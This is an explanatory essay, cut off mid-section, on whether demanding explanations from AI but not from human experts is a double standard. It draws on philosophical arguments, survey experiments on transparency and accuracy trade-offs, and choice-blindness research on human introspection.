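# Is it a double standard to demand explanations from AI but not from human experts?

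## The argument that the demand is inconsistent

People who rely on experts seldom know how those experts reach their decisions. Passengers board aircraft without access to the pilot's thinking, and patients accept diagnoses without access to the doctor's. They rely instead on credentials (licences, qualifications or certificates that serve as evidence of competence) and track records (measured past performance on the same task). Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the same work, but many legislators, engineers and ethicists also want them to explain how they reach each decision. Defenders of the double standard argument reply that AI is no more opaque than human experts, so it is inconsistent to demand more transparency from it.

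Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, posted a short version of the argument on Twitter in February 2020. He imagined a cancer patient who has to choose between two surgeons. One is a "black box" AI, a system whose workings nobody can follow, and it cures 90 per cent of its patients. The other is human and cures 80 per cent. Hinton asked whether people wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

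An audience at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had faced a similar choice in December 2018. They could choose a human surgeon who could explain everything but had a 15 per cent chance of killing the patient, or a robot that answered no questions and had a 2 per cent chance of failure. All but one voted for the robot. Both stories make the choice easy by stipulating that the patient knows the two rates and knows that they apply to a case like hers, and that the more accurate surgeon must be the opaque one. A real patient might reasonably ask which patients the figures came from, and whether somebody could build an equally good robot that is easier to understand.

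The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, an article about Hinton's efforts to interest physicians in AI, shows more clearly why he thinks the human surgeon has no real advantage in transparency. He wrote a "2" on a piece of paper and asked what made it a two. If pressed, people will list some features, he said, but he could show them other twos that have none of those features. He thinks radiologists likewise recognise what they see in a scan without knowing exactly how. This is persuasive as an account of perception, but it applies to medicine less well than it seems to, because anyone who can read can check that the figure is a 2, while hardly any patient can check what a scan shows.

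### What an explanation might be

Much of the dispute depends on what people mean when they ask for an explanation, and one example can distinguish the possible meanings. A dermatologist looks at a mole on a patient's back and decides to remove it.

A decision-maker is opaque when the people who rely on it cannot inspect or follow how it actually decides. The dermatologist is opaque in this sense, because her patient cannot see what went on in her head between the glance and the decision, and she cannot see all of it either. An AI system that classifies photographs of moles is opaque too. Following the researcher Anders Søgaard, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* distinguishes two kinds of opacity it may have. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Tiny changes in the data or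 in the order of the examples can alter the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot tell why the finished model gives a certain output for a certain input. A patient who wants to know why the system flagged her mole faces inference opacity.

A causal explanation is an account of what happened inside the decision-maker to produce the decision. For example, a dermatologist may decide to remove a mole because a patch of colour at one edge set off a trained response, or because they missed a melanoma last week and have been quicker to remove moles since.

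A doctor's stated reasons are the considerations she cites for a decision, whether or not they produced it. For example, she might tell a patient that a mole has an irregular border and has grown since the spring. If she constructed this explanation after deciding, it is post hoc, as is one that a separate software tool constructs for an AI system after the fact. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision. It can be both post hoc and faithful, since people sometimes reconstruct their own thinking correctly.

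A justification shows that a decision is correct or permissible, whatever produced it. If growing moles with irregular borders are dangerous often enough, then removing this one was right, even if last week's mistake was what led her to remove it. Justification is central to Muralidharan and Savulescu's position in *All you need is…. justification* (2026). They argue that an algorithm that helps people understand why its decision is correct does more than a transparent one for procedural fairness, trustworthiness and contestability, which is the ability of the person affected to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered.

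A patient who asks "why?" could be after any of these. She usually gets stated reasons and takes them for a causal explanation.

### Human reasons and the inside of the machine

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) is the fullest statement of the double standard argument. In it, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues first argue that the reasons people give do not reveal the process behind their decisions. Someone who assesses loan applications or the risk of reoffending relies heavily on impressions and hunches below the level of conscious belief, and a loan officer may favour a well-groomed applicant over a scruffy one without realising it. People are also often mistaken about their own motives, as psychologists have found, and they are good at inventing a rationale afterwards. Even a judge who announces how much weight she gave each sentencing factor has not shown how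 she arrived at those weights.

Next they look at what reformers ask of AI. A traditional program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A deep learning system, which is a large network of simple connected units, develops its method during training, as the strength of the connections is adjusted, and neither its developer nor its operator knows in advance how it will treat a new case. Many proposals therefore ask for access to the system's inner workings. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, recommended in a 2017 draft that a system's logic and rules be available to its overseers where possible, and raised the idea of systems that illuminate the "cognitive processes" leading to their conclusions. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee went further. It wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in certain safety-critical fields, "even at the potential expense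 of power and accuracy", and accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks for some purposes.

Zerilli and colleagues point out that, as far as they know, nobody has ever required a comparable explanation from a human decision-maker. A magistrate who refuses bail, for example, has to give reasons but does not have to describe the neural activity behind her decision. They fear that the stricter rule for machines will keep better tools out of medicine, law and finance, where better decisions would be most valuable.

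The argument so far shows that people and machines are treated differently, but there may be a good reason for that. To show that the human standard is also right for machines, the authors consider what explanations of decisions are for. Most human decisions involve what philosophers call practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do and how to justify it. Someone who has spent months deciding whether to buy a house will explain the choice in a few sentences, usually by naming the one factor that mattered most. The authors think official decisions have the same form. A parole board and a house-buyer both start from beliefs and desires and end with a decision, although the content differs and the board may have a legal duty to give reasons.

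One could object that public decisions differ from personal ones. A person may refuse to move to Auckland because she doesn't like it, but an official could not defend a policy that way. Zerilli and colleagues accept the example but reply that it affects only which reasons are acceptable, not the structure of the reasoning. That seems right, but officials also owe somebody their reasons, and the shared structure doesn't determine what they owe.

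### Dennett's three stances

The paper makes the point about levels of explanation more exact by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three "stances" for explaining and predicting what a thing does.

Taking the physical stance means treating the thing as matter and reasoning from its mass, velocity or molecular structure. Taking the design stance means ignoring the physics and reasoning from what the parts are for. Dennett's example is a small child who can work a video recorder because she knows what each button is designed to do, though she has no idea what goes on inside it. Taking the intentional stance means ignoring the mechanism as well and reasoning from beliefs and desires. Suppose Mary spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. Those two facts explain very well why she stays at home on a Saturday night. A catalogue of her brain states that night would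 contain vastly more information, but neither Mary nor her friends could use it.

Research on everyday explanation shows fairly clearly why the extra detail is useless to Mary's friends. People who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else. They expect a selection of the important factors, given as part of a conversation in which a considerate speaker offers only what is relevant and necessary. When they ask about Mary, they want her reasons for acting and seldom the causes that operated on her. A design-level account of a decision fails to meet most of these expectations. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that an account of the machine's inside is the wrong kind of explanation for someone who wants to understand a decision about her loan, and not even an ideal that practical explanations fall short of.

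One can take the same three stances towards a neural network. The physical stance describes currents in a chip, and the design stance describes layers of units and the strengths of the connections between them. Dennett's intentional stance does not require a brain, and the authors argue that it can apply to any system with internal states that represent things and change according to formal rules. They claim that some descriptions of a credit-scoring model do the job that talk of reasons does for people, though they do not claim that the model has desires. The most useful of these descriptions, they say, shows the person affected how much each factor counted.

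Software can often estimate this without opening the model. It varies the inputs around a particular case, watches how the output changes, and builds a simple description of the model's behaviour in that neighbourhood. Zerilli and colleagues take their examples of how to present the results from work by Reuben Binns and others, who devised four styles of explanation for car insurance. One sample tells a driver how each factor affected the predicted chance of an accident:

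| Factor | Effect on the predicted chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Age | Lowers it strongly |
| Driving experience | Lowers it strongly |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Lowers it slightly |
| Trips taken at night | Raise it moderately |
| Miles driven per month | Raise it slightly |

A second style tells the driver what would have changed the outcome, for instance that she would have reached the cheapest tier if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. A third describes a similar past customer, and a fourth gives the share of drivers in various groups who qualified. The authors find the first style, the list of influences, especially close to what a judge provides when she sets out her findings of fact or explains a sentence. If the judge's explanation is adequate, they see no reason to reject the insurer's.

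The comparison is good, but it misses a difference. When a judge tells a defendant that his previous convictions counted heavily, she is also claiming that they should, and he can dispute that. The table shows how the model's prediction changes, but it contains no claim that the prediction should change that way. It is a partial causal explanation, in the terms set out above. A nurse who works night shifts and wants to know why she should pay more for driving home from work is asking for a justification, which someone at the insurance company will have to provide.

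The explanation may also be inaccurate, since a simplified description of a complicated model can leave out what mattered in a given case. Zerilli and colleagues would not be troubled by this in principle, because they distinguish usefulness from truth and regard human reasons as similar simplifications of what goes on in the brain. Still, the insurer has one advantage over a human expert such as a loan officer, whose decision can't be rerun. The insurer can run the model again with fewer night trips and see whether the price falls.

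### Standards that follow the stakes

Explanation is only one of the ways institutions keep decision-makers in check. Zerilli and colleagues place it within a wider scheme that also includes two kinds of auditing.

Performance-based auditing checks whether the person or system actually does the work properly. It requires continued monitoring, for example through independent reviews, annual reports, compulsory training for people or software upgrades for machines, and the publication of official reasons. The paper calls performance-based auditing the "Rolls Royce standard". Accreditation-based auditing checks only whether the person or system has the right qualifications and background. A university degree would meet this standard, as would a certificate that a software product obtained before a government agency bought it.

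They see these as the two ends of a scale. Medical screening, social work and parole decisions call for strict performance-based auditing combined with some form of certification. For a system that recommends films or ranks web pages, accreditation may be enough. A decision's place on the scale depends on how much is at stake. It should not matter whether a human or a machine makes the decision, unless there is a compelling political, economic or social reason.

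The paper uses this rule to answer several arguments for treating AI more strictly. One is that a single algorithm may govern millions of cases, while a human official sees only a few. The paper replies that a supreme court binds a whole country, and that wide reach just means high stakes, which call for the stricter standard whether a human or a machine makes the decision. Another argument is that a diagnostic tool built on old medical knowledge will be biased towards old treatments. The paper replies that a doctor who has stopped reading will have the same bias, and that compulsory upgrades would do for the tool what continuing education does for the doctor. It also rejects the argument that AI needs more transparency because it cannot be punished, on the ground that punishment exists to restrain motives that machines lack.

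Committees are a harder case for Zerilli and colleagues, because public bodies often decide in groups whose members must give reasons to defend their views to one another. Zerilli and colleagues accept this but question how good those reasons are. They cite a 1978 experiment in which people were more willing to let a stranger jump a photocopier queue when she added that she had to make copies, which is no reason at all. They admit that a photocopier queue is not a public committee, and the experiment is weak evidence that the quality of reasons matters so little when colleagues have the time and motive to examine them. Their stronger answer is that a fair comparison would set one machine against one person, or a group against a system of several checks.

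The scheme lists published reasons as a performance-based measure, alongside reviews of how well the work turns out. This grouping is odd, because a tool such as Hinton's surgeon can have an excellent record without offering reasons, and an official can publish careful reasons for decisions that turn out badly. A rule that standards should depend on the stakes does not determine whether a high-stakes decision needs published reasons more than a good record.

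### What the authors claim, and what Hill makes of it

The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the whole case to two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers are.
2. If opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers are, then the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken.

In Hill's restatement, AI and humans are equally transparent and should therefore be treated equally, so the concern about AI's opacity is mistaken. He supports the claim of equal transparency as Zerilli and colleagues do, with evidence that people rationalise their decisions afterwards and act on hunches they cannot inspect. He bases the step to equal treatment on the thought that society accepts human decision-makers despite their limited transparency, so the same degree of transparency is good enough for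 AI. The restatement is useful because its form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that AI and humans are equally transparent or find a reason to treat them differently even if they are.

It is also blunter than the original. Zerilli and colleagues want algorithmic systems to be more transparent, and they think the law should include a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. They disagree about the form the explanation should take, and in particular they reject the assumption that looking inside the machine is the best form. They say only that AI can already meet the human standard "in some respects". They would not support a company that refused to tell a driver anything about her premium.

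Zerilli and colleagues also do not insist on equal standards in all circumstances. If AI became much more accurate and much less discriminatory than people, they think a stricter standard for it would probably be justified, since there would be little point in adopting machines that did no better than the people they replaced. They add that this does not yet support stricter standards of explanation, because nobody, to their knowledge, has argued that algorithms could be more transparent than humans. Still, their view that a wide enough lead over human experts could be a reason to regulate a machine more strictly is in tension with Hinton's surgeon example, where he treats the higher cure rate as a reason to stop worrying about explanations.

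### Which standard should move

A charge of inconsistency shows at most that two standards conflict. Suppose a hospital demands a written explanation for every mole that its AI system flags, but none for the moles that its dermatologists decide to remove. The hospital could end the inconsistency either by dropping the demand on the system or by extending it to the dermatologists. The double standard argument needs a further reason to show that the demand on AI must be dropped.

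Zerilli and colleagues also argue that short explanations in terms of reasons serve people better than technical ones, and that banning opaque systems would reduce accuracy. These are arguments against demanding to know how an AI system works internally, but not against asking more of human experts. The evidence about human opacity actually supports asking more of them. To show that AI is no worse than a human expert, Zerilli and colleagues stress how often experts are wrong about their own reasons and how much prejudice those reasons can conceal. But to show that AI need be no better, they have to treat the explanations experts provide as adequate. The more damaging the evidence is, the harder it becomes to regard the existing human standard as good enough for anyone.

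Their own rule about stakes supports the same conclusion. If parole decisions call for the Rolls Royce standard whoever makes them, then a parole board that never checks how its decisions turned out falls short of that standard. Consistency would require demanding more of the board before demanding less of any software. On this reading, the argument is a case for reforming human institutions, and the treatment of AI is one application of it.

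The hospital might also keep both rules. Treating two things differently is inconsistent only if they are alike in the respects that matter. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard of transparency for two kinds of situation.

Critics of the double standard argument point to four main differences between human experts and AI that might matter. Human experts are accountable for their decisions and bear consequences if they are wrong. They have the same kind of mind as the people who rely on them, so those people can often guess how an expert is thinking without being told. They can give reasons and respond to questions, as *AI in Cardiac Imaging* acknowledges, though it describes the human brain as a black box that medicine has lived with for millennia. Their errors are also more predictable than those of AI, which is roughly why Hill rejects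 the argument that equal transparency justifies equal treatment.

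## Survey experiments on what people ask of humans and algorithms

Many people want AI to reason the way they do, at least when it is equally accurate. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described three equally accurate kinds of AI to 150 Americans in an online survey. The first could not accurately explain how it reached its output. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign. The third could too, and it was designed to approach problems as a thoughtful, informed person would. Participants chose between them for 16 kinds of task. A clear majority picked the third, human-like system for five, including moral advice, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. In more detailed questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over half rated a truthful explanation of how the system decided as essential or very desirable.

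The wording favored the human-like system, since few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful". The survey also left out human experts, so it cannot show whether people ask more of AI than of them.

### Two standards, both high

Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) ran three experiments, with about 200 people in each, comparing the explanations people demand from humans and from algorithms. They report them in the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*. Half the respondents read about a human expert and half about an algorithm with the same task, which was to assess a car thief's risk of reoffending, screen video interviews or diagnose illness from scans. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the decision-maker should have to explain exactly what information it considered and exactly how it weighed it. A third question asked whether it was acceptable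 not to explain, and the researchers reversed its score before averaging.

| Task | Transparency demanded of the human | Transparency demanded of the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing a defendant | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Screening applicants | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Diagnosing from scans | 5.43 | 5.77 |

People do hold two standards, then, since they demanded more of the algorithm in all three experiments and chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences. But the largest gap is less than one point, and every score is above the midpoint of 4. These respondents wanted even a judge to explain exactly how she weighed the evidence about a defendant, which the double standard argument assumes people don't ask of human experts. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing with such a demand in a survey, so they might insist on it less in practice, but that is also true of their demands on the algorithm.

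### The illusion of understanding a judge

Bonezzi and colleagues think people are more lenient with human experts partly because they wrongly believe they understand them. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how well one understands how something works the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, someone may feel sure she understands a zip until a child asks how the teeth lock together. Researchers usually test for the illusion by asking people for a detailed explanation and seeing how far their confidence falls.

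Experiments 1A, 1B and 1C each had about 400 participants, who read about a judge, a recruiter or a radiologist, or about an algorithm doing the same task. They rated how well they understood the decision-making process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half gave their rating straight away, while the rest first had to explain the process in detail and write "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

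Those who gave their rating straight away put their understanding of the judge at 5.35 and of the algorithm at 3.96, a difference of 1.39 points. Among those who had tried to explain the process first, the figures were 3.22 and 3.03, a difference of only 0.19. The explanation task lowered the average for the judge by 2.13 points and the average for the algorithm by 0.93. People had been far too confident about the judge, and more realistic about the algorithm. The other two experiments had similar results:

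| Decision-maker | Understanding, rated straight away | Understanding, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm screening applicants | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

The recruiter still led by 0.80 points after the explanation task. Most adults have been to a job interview and some have conducted one, so their sense of understanding may be partly real.

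Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021) reports the same illusion in medicine, based on five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. People overestimated how well they understood doctors' decisions, and believed they understood them better than decisions made by algorithms. The authors conclude that this illusion and the feeling that algorithms are hard to understand both contribute to people's reluctance to use medical AI.

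### Projection

Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the difference to projection. When people wonder how a judge assesses a defendant, they imagine how they would do it themselves and assume that the judge does much the same. They are less likely to do this with an algorithm because it seems less like them.

In experiment 2 the researchers tried to change how well people thought they could do the judge's job. Some of the 400 respondents read that ordinary people are pretty good at assessing the risk of reoffending, and others read that ordinary people are very bad at it. The first group rated their understanding of how they themselves would decide at 4.53, against 3.98 for the second. They also claimed to understand a judge better (4.64 against 3.76), but not an algorithm (3.96 against 3.99). Across the whole experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood their own way of deciding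 correlated at .760 with their ratings for the judge and .478 with their ratings for the algorithm, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Projection predicts this difference, but .478 is well above zero, so people may project onto algorithms to some extent, or some respondents may give high ratings to everything.

Experiment 3 made the human expert seem less familiar. Another 400 people read about a radiologist or an algorithm that diagnoses osteoarthritis, and some of them first wrote about how they differed from that radiologist or algorithm. People who didn't do this exercise rated their understanding of the radiologist at 4.17 and of the algorithm at 3.23. Among those who did, the ratings were 3.25 and 3.51, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers measured the illusion of understanding by how far ratings fell after people tried to explain the process. The exercise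 reduced that fall from 1.06 points to 0.36 for the radiologist but made no significant difference for the algorithm.

This fits projection, but a simpler explanation is possible. The obvious difference between most people and a radiologist is the radiologist's years of training, and being reminded of that might lower anyone's confidence. Bonezzi and colleagues regard projection as only part of the explanation, since some of the illusion remained after the exercise. They also point out that projection could make people trust human experts less. Someone who knows that she would favour applicants of her own background may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer the algorithm.

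### From the illusion to a policy

Bonezzi and colleagues end by asking whether society holds algorithms to unreasonably high standards of transparency. They suggest it may be impractical, and perhaps harmful, to hold algorithms that are inscrutable but more accurate to a higher standard than people "that we delude ourselves to understand".

The experiments provide limited support for this. All the respondents were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the researchers screened out anyone unwilling to write answers. Online workers may feel differently about algorithms from the rest of the public, although they are probably not the only people who overestimate how well they understand judges.

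A more important limitation is that no judges, recruiters or radiologists took part. The experiments show how little laypeople know about how judges decide, but a judge might be able to explain much of what they don't know. A radiologist could point to the worn cartilage that led her to diagnose osteoarthritis, even if the patient had no idea beforehand what she would look for. The paper also claims that judges have no obligation to explain how they decide. This is too sweeping, because a magistrate who refuses bail has to give reasons.

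The experiments also did not test how the illusion relates to the double standard. Some respondents said how much transparency they wanted, and others said how well they understood the decision-maker. Nobody checked whether people who discover that they do not understand a judge then demand less transparency from the algorithm. They might instead demand more from the judge, which would be just as consistent.

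The researchers did connect understanding to trust. In experiment 4, 300 people imagined that a recruiter or an algorithm had rejected them for a job. Their average trust in the decision was 4.05 out of 7 for the recruiter and 2.88 for the algorithm. The researchers' statistical analysis attributed 0.44 points of this gap to differences in understanding, and 0.74 points remained. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms* (Young, 2022) suggests that a judge's long and competitive career also earns her trust, and that a solid track record could do the same for an algorithm. The respondents in experiment 4 had no information about how often the recruiter or the algorithm was right.

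Even if the illusion fully explained the double standard, the standard might still be justified. Suppose a patient demands an explanation from a diagnostic system only because she wrongly thinks she knows how her doctor reasons. Her reason is bad, but there could be a good reason she has not thought of, such as that the doctor has to answer for mistakes. Projection also may not always mislead people, if their minds are similar enough that they often guess correctly.

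### When an explanation costs accuracy

People were divided in an experiment on a choice like the one between Hinton's two surgeons. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people, mostly in the UK, to choose an AI system for an organisation. They could have 75 per cent accuracy with full transparency, 85 per cent with partial transparency, or 95 per cent with none. The average choice was the middle system, but the spread of the answers implies that roughly a third of participants chose each one. Those who chose full transparency accepted five times as many errors as the system with none would make.

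People's choices depended somewhat on what the system was for. The odds of choosing greater accuracy were nearly twice as high for diagnosing eye disease as for hiring or credit scoring, and about 1.7 times as high as for selecting offenders for rehabilitation. Together, though, the system's use, the wording and whether people had to justify their choice explained only about 4 per cent of the variation. People who enjoy engaging with technology were more likely to choose transparency.

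Two English citizens' juries produced a much sharper contrast. In February 2019, 36 members of the public spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the same kind of choice, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, describe. There were four scenarios. In the criminal justice one, according to HeRC, a research centre involved in the juries, AI would decide who should get a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual court procedure. The jurors voted as follows:

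| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applications | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons largely concerned how the person affected could use an explanation. A rejected applicant could use it to improve her next application, and an offender could learn what to work on. A patient who gets a kidney mainly needs to know that there is a match. One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice than in stroke diagnosis.

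Some jurors reasoned about stroke diagnosis much as defenders of the double standard argument do. They saw little need for AI to explain how it reached a diagnosis, because doctors do not usually do so. But they were willing to demand explanations in other areas, even from a system that was more accurate than human experts.

The choice of witnesses may partly explain the contrast. For the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people who have had strokes. For the other two, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems but not be subject to them. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the juries' findings can be read as ambivalence instead of a clear preference for accuracy. The kidney votes give this reading some support. Thirteen of the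 36 jurors thought it fairly or very important for a person to receive an explanation, yet 33 chose the system that gave almost none.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar tension in seven studies with 2,475 participants. People rated explanations as more than moderately important whether a system was 60 or 90 per cent accurate. They cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce. But when they had to place a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one with no accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy on average. High stakes slightly strengthened this preference, though the effect was tiny in the largest study, which had 1,344 participants. Nussberger and colleagues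 note that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive.

High stakes alone therefore don't predict whether people will prefer accuracy or explanations. The jurors treated stroke diagnosis and criminal justice in opposite ways, though both are serious matters. In medicine at least, most of the jurors would side with Hinton, so the double standard does less to keep accurate tools out of hospitals than one might expect from the demand for explanations.

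### Explanations that persuade too well

Recent research on skin disease suggests that explanations can mislead the people who receive them, although all these choices assume that they help. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes an experiment in which primary care doctors and laypeople made diagnoses from images of skin lesions. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw an explanation, sometimes written by a language model. The explanations may have done more harm than good in some situations because they were too persuasive. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), which appears to cover the same research, adds that the benefits and risks depended on the user's expertise.

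Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* that merely believing an explanation is available can make people think they understand an algorithm and rely on the algorithm without good grounds. A hospital that puts a link to an explanation beside every AI diagnosis could therefore give patients the same false confidence about the algorithm that they already have about their doctors.

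## The choice blindness experiments and what human explanations are worth

Patients may understand little about how a doctor decides, but that would matter less if the doctor could explain it accurately. Defenders of the double standard argument doubt that she can. They cite psychology experiments in which people sincerely gave wrong explanations for their own choices, and the most striking of these experiments used a card trick.

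### Explaining the wrong face

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues told 120 people that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. An experimenter held up two photographs of women and asked which one the participant found more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials he then asked the participant to explain the choice.

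Each participant saw 15 pairs of photographs of women, and on three of them the experimenter secretly switched the photographs. He had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one, so he could hand over the face the participant had rejected while his sleeve covered the one she had chosen. About two seconds later, she was looking at the face she had rejected and explaining why she preferred it.

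The experimenter performed the trick badly for two people, who saw how it worked, so the researchers excluded them. In the remaining 354 switched trials, participants noticed something wrong at the time in only 46, or 13 per cent. The researchers described the switches in an interview afterwards, and anyone who then claimed to have noticed could pick out the photographs that had seemed suspicious. Even counting these late detections, participants caught no more than 26 per cent of the switches.

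The faces were not especially hard to tell apart. Independent raters gave one set of pairs an average similarity of 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the other 3.4, and participants were no better at noticing switches in the less similar set. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but even people with both unlimited time and the less similar faces immediately noticed at most 27 per cent of the switches. Among participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a switch.

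Raters who didn't know which choices had been switched found the explanations for switched and ordinary choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, as when a man who had picked a blonde woman said he chose the dark-haired woman in the switched photo for her hair color. Others fitted only the original face, such as praise for a woman's smile when the woman in the switched photo looked solemn. Some people evidently remembered something of their real reasons, even though they had missed the switch.

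Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. They also mention a radical interpretation, that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices too, since those explanations look just the same. But the similarity isn't enough to show that the ordinary explanations are invented. A witness who misremembers an accident can be as detailed and confident as one who remembers it correctly, and we don't conclude from this that both are wrong.

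### Four identical pairs of stockings

*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents choice blindness as a way of continuing the work of the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In their 1977 article *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

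Another of their experiments is closer to what a recruiter does. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and rigid and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings and insisted that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A recruiter could make the same mistake and sincerely blame a candidate's manner for a dislike that had another cause.

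Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that the attempt largely failed, because their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Still, cases chosen this way cannot show how often people are wrong in general. The stocking result also applies only to the shoppers as a group, because some would have picked the right-hand pair wherever it lay, and the researchers could not tell which ones. The card trick avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which face each person chose.

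### From human confabulation to equal opacity

Zerilli and colleagues base their claim about human opacity partly on psychological evidence of this kind, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses choice blindness more directly. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023), he answers four common criticisms of deep neural networks: that they need too much data, fail too easily, cannot be understood, and exploit their rewards without learning real solutions. He thinks these criticisms compare the networks unfairly with people. The earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human performance.

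On the third criticism, Buckner compares people with the software that explains a network's outputs. The software has no direct access to what drove the network, so it has to infer a rationale. He thinks people are in the same position when they explain their own decisions. The philosopher Uwe Peters disputes this in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022), where he quotes Buckner's conclusion that unbiased assessments of transparency "would score humans similarly to DNNs" (deep neural networks).

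A choice between two faces is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Participants had nothing at stake and no agreed standard for what made a face attractive. A radiologist has criteria she learned before she saw the scan, and a colleague can look at the same scan and dispute what she reports. Johansson and colleagues also have no doubt that most participants would have spotted the switches immediately if their task had been to look for them. Checking that a scan belongs to the right patient is a similar task.

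We shouldn't exaggerate the difference between trivial and expert choices, though. A job interviewer has plenty of room to rely on vague impressions, and so does the loan officer who prefers well-groomed applicants. High stakes don't guarantee that experts know their own reasons. The experiments don't measure how often experts misreport their reasons in their own work, and Buckner would need that measurement to compare them with a neural network.

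Failing to notice the switch also doesn't show that a participant never knew their reasons. They might have chosen a face for its smile, known this at the time, and then lost track of it when they were shown the wrong photograph. The experimenter asked for an explanation only after the switch, and an answer given before it might have been correct.

Peters also points out a gap in the logic. Zerilli and colleagues start from the premise that people are frequently mistaken about their motives, and end by rejecting the claim that human decisions are more transparent because one can inspect them more deeply. But people could often be mistaken and still be more transparent than a neural network in some cases. Peters reads Zerilli and colleagues as denying that any such cases exist, though in the sentence he quotes they may only be denying that humans are more transparent as a rule. Even that weaker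 conclusion requires comparing how often human and machine explanations are wrong, and a list of human errors covers only the human side.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers a different defence of introspection, arguing that sceptics who cite the stockings confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that people could be expected to introspect only the process. A shopper may know that she felt each pair and settled on the last, without knowing why the last one appealed to her. This may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant much. If the recruiter disliked his accent, he wants to know that, whether or not she could have found it by introspection.

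### When people know why they chose

Newer evidence suggests that people can describe very accurately how they make some decisions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 1,144 Americans. In the first three, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described both options by nine features, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants reported how much each feature had counted and what method they had used to choose.

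The researchers then inferred from each person's choices what had influenced them. In the standard model, each feature has a weight, and a person multiplies an option's score on each feature by that weight and adds up the results. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. A home that scores 1 for size and 0 for its kitchen is worth 0.75, while one with the opposite scores is worth 0.20, so this person chooses the bigger home. The researchers also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding by a single feature or treating every relevant feature as equally important. They tested which weights and method best fitted each person's choices, and compared these with what the person had reported.

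| Choices | Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | Reported the best-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | 35% |
| Homes, different set for each person | 0.86 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 47% |

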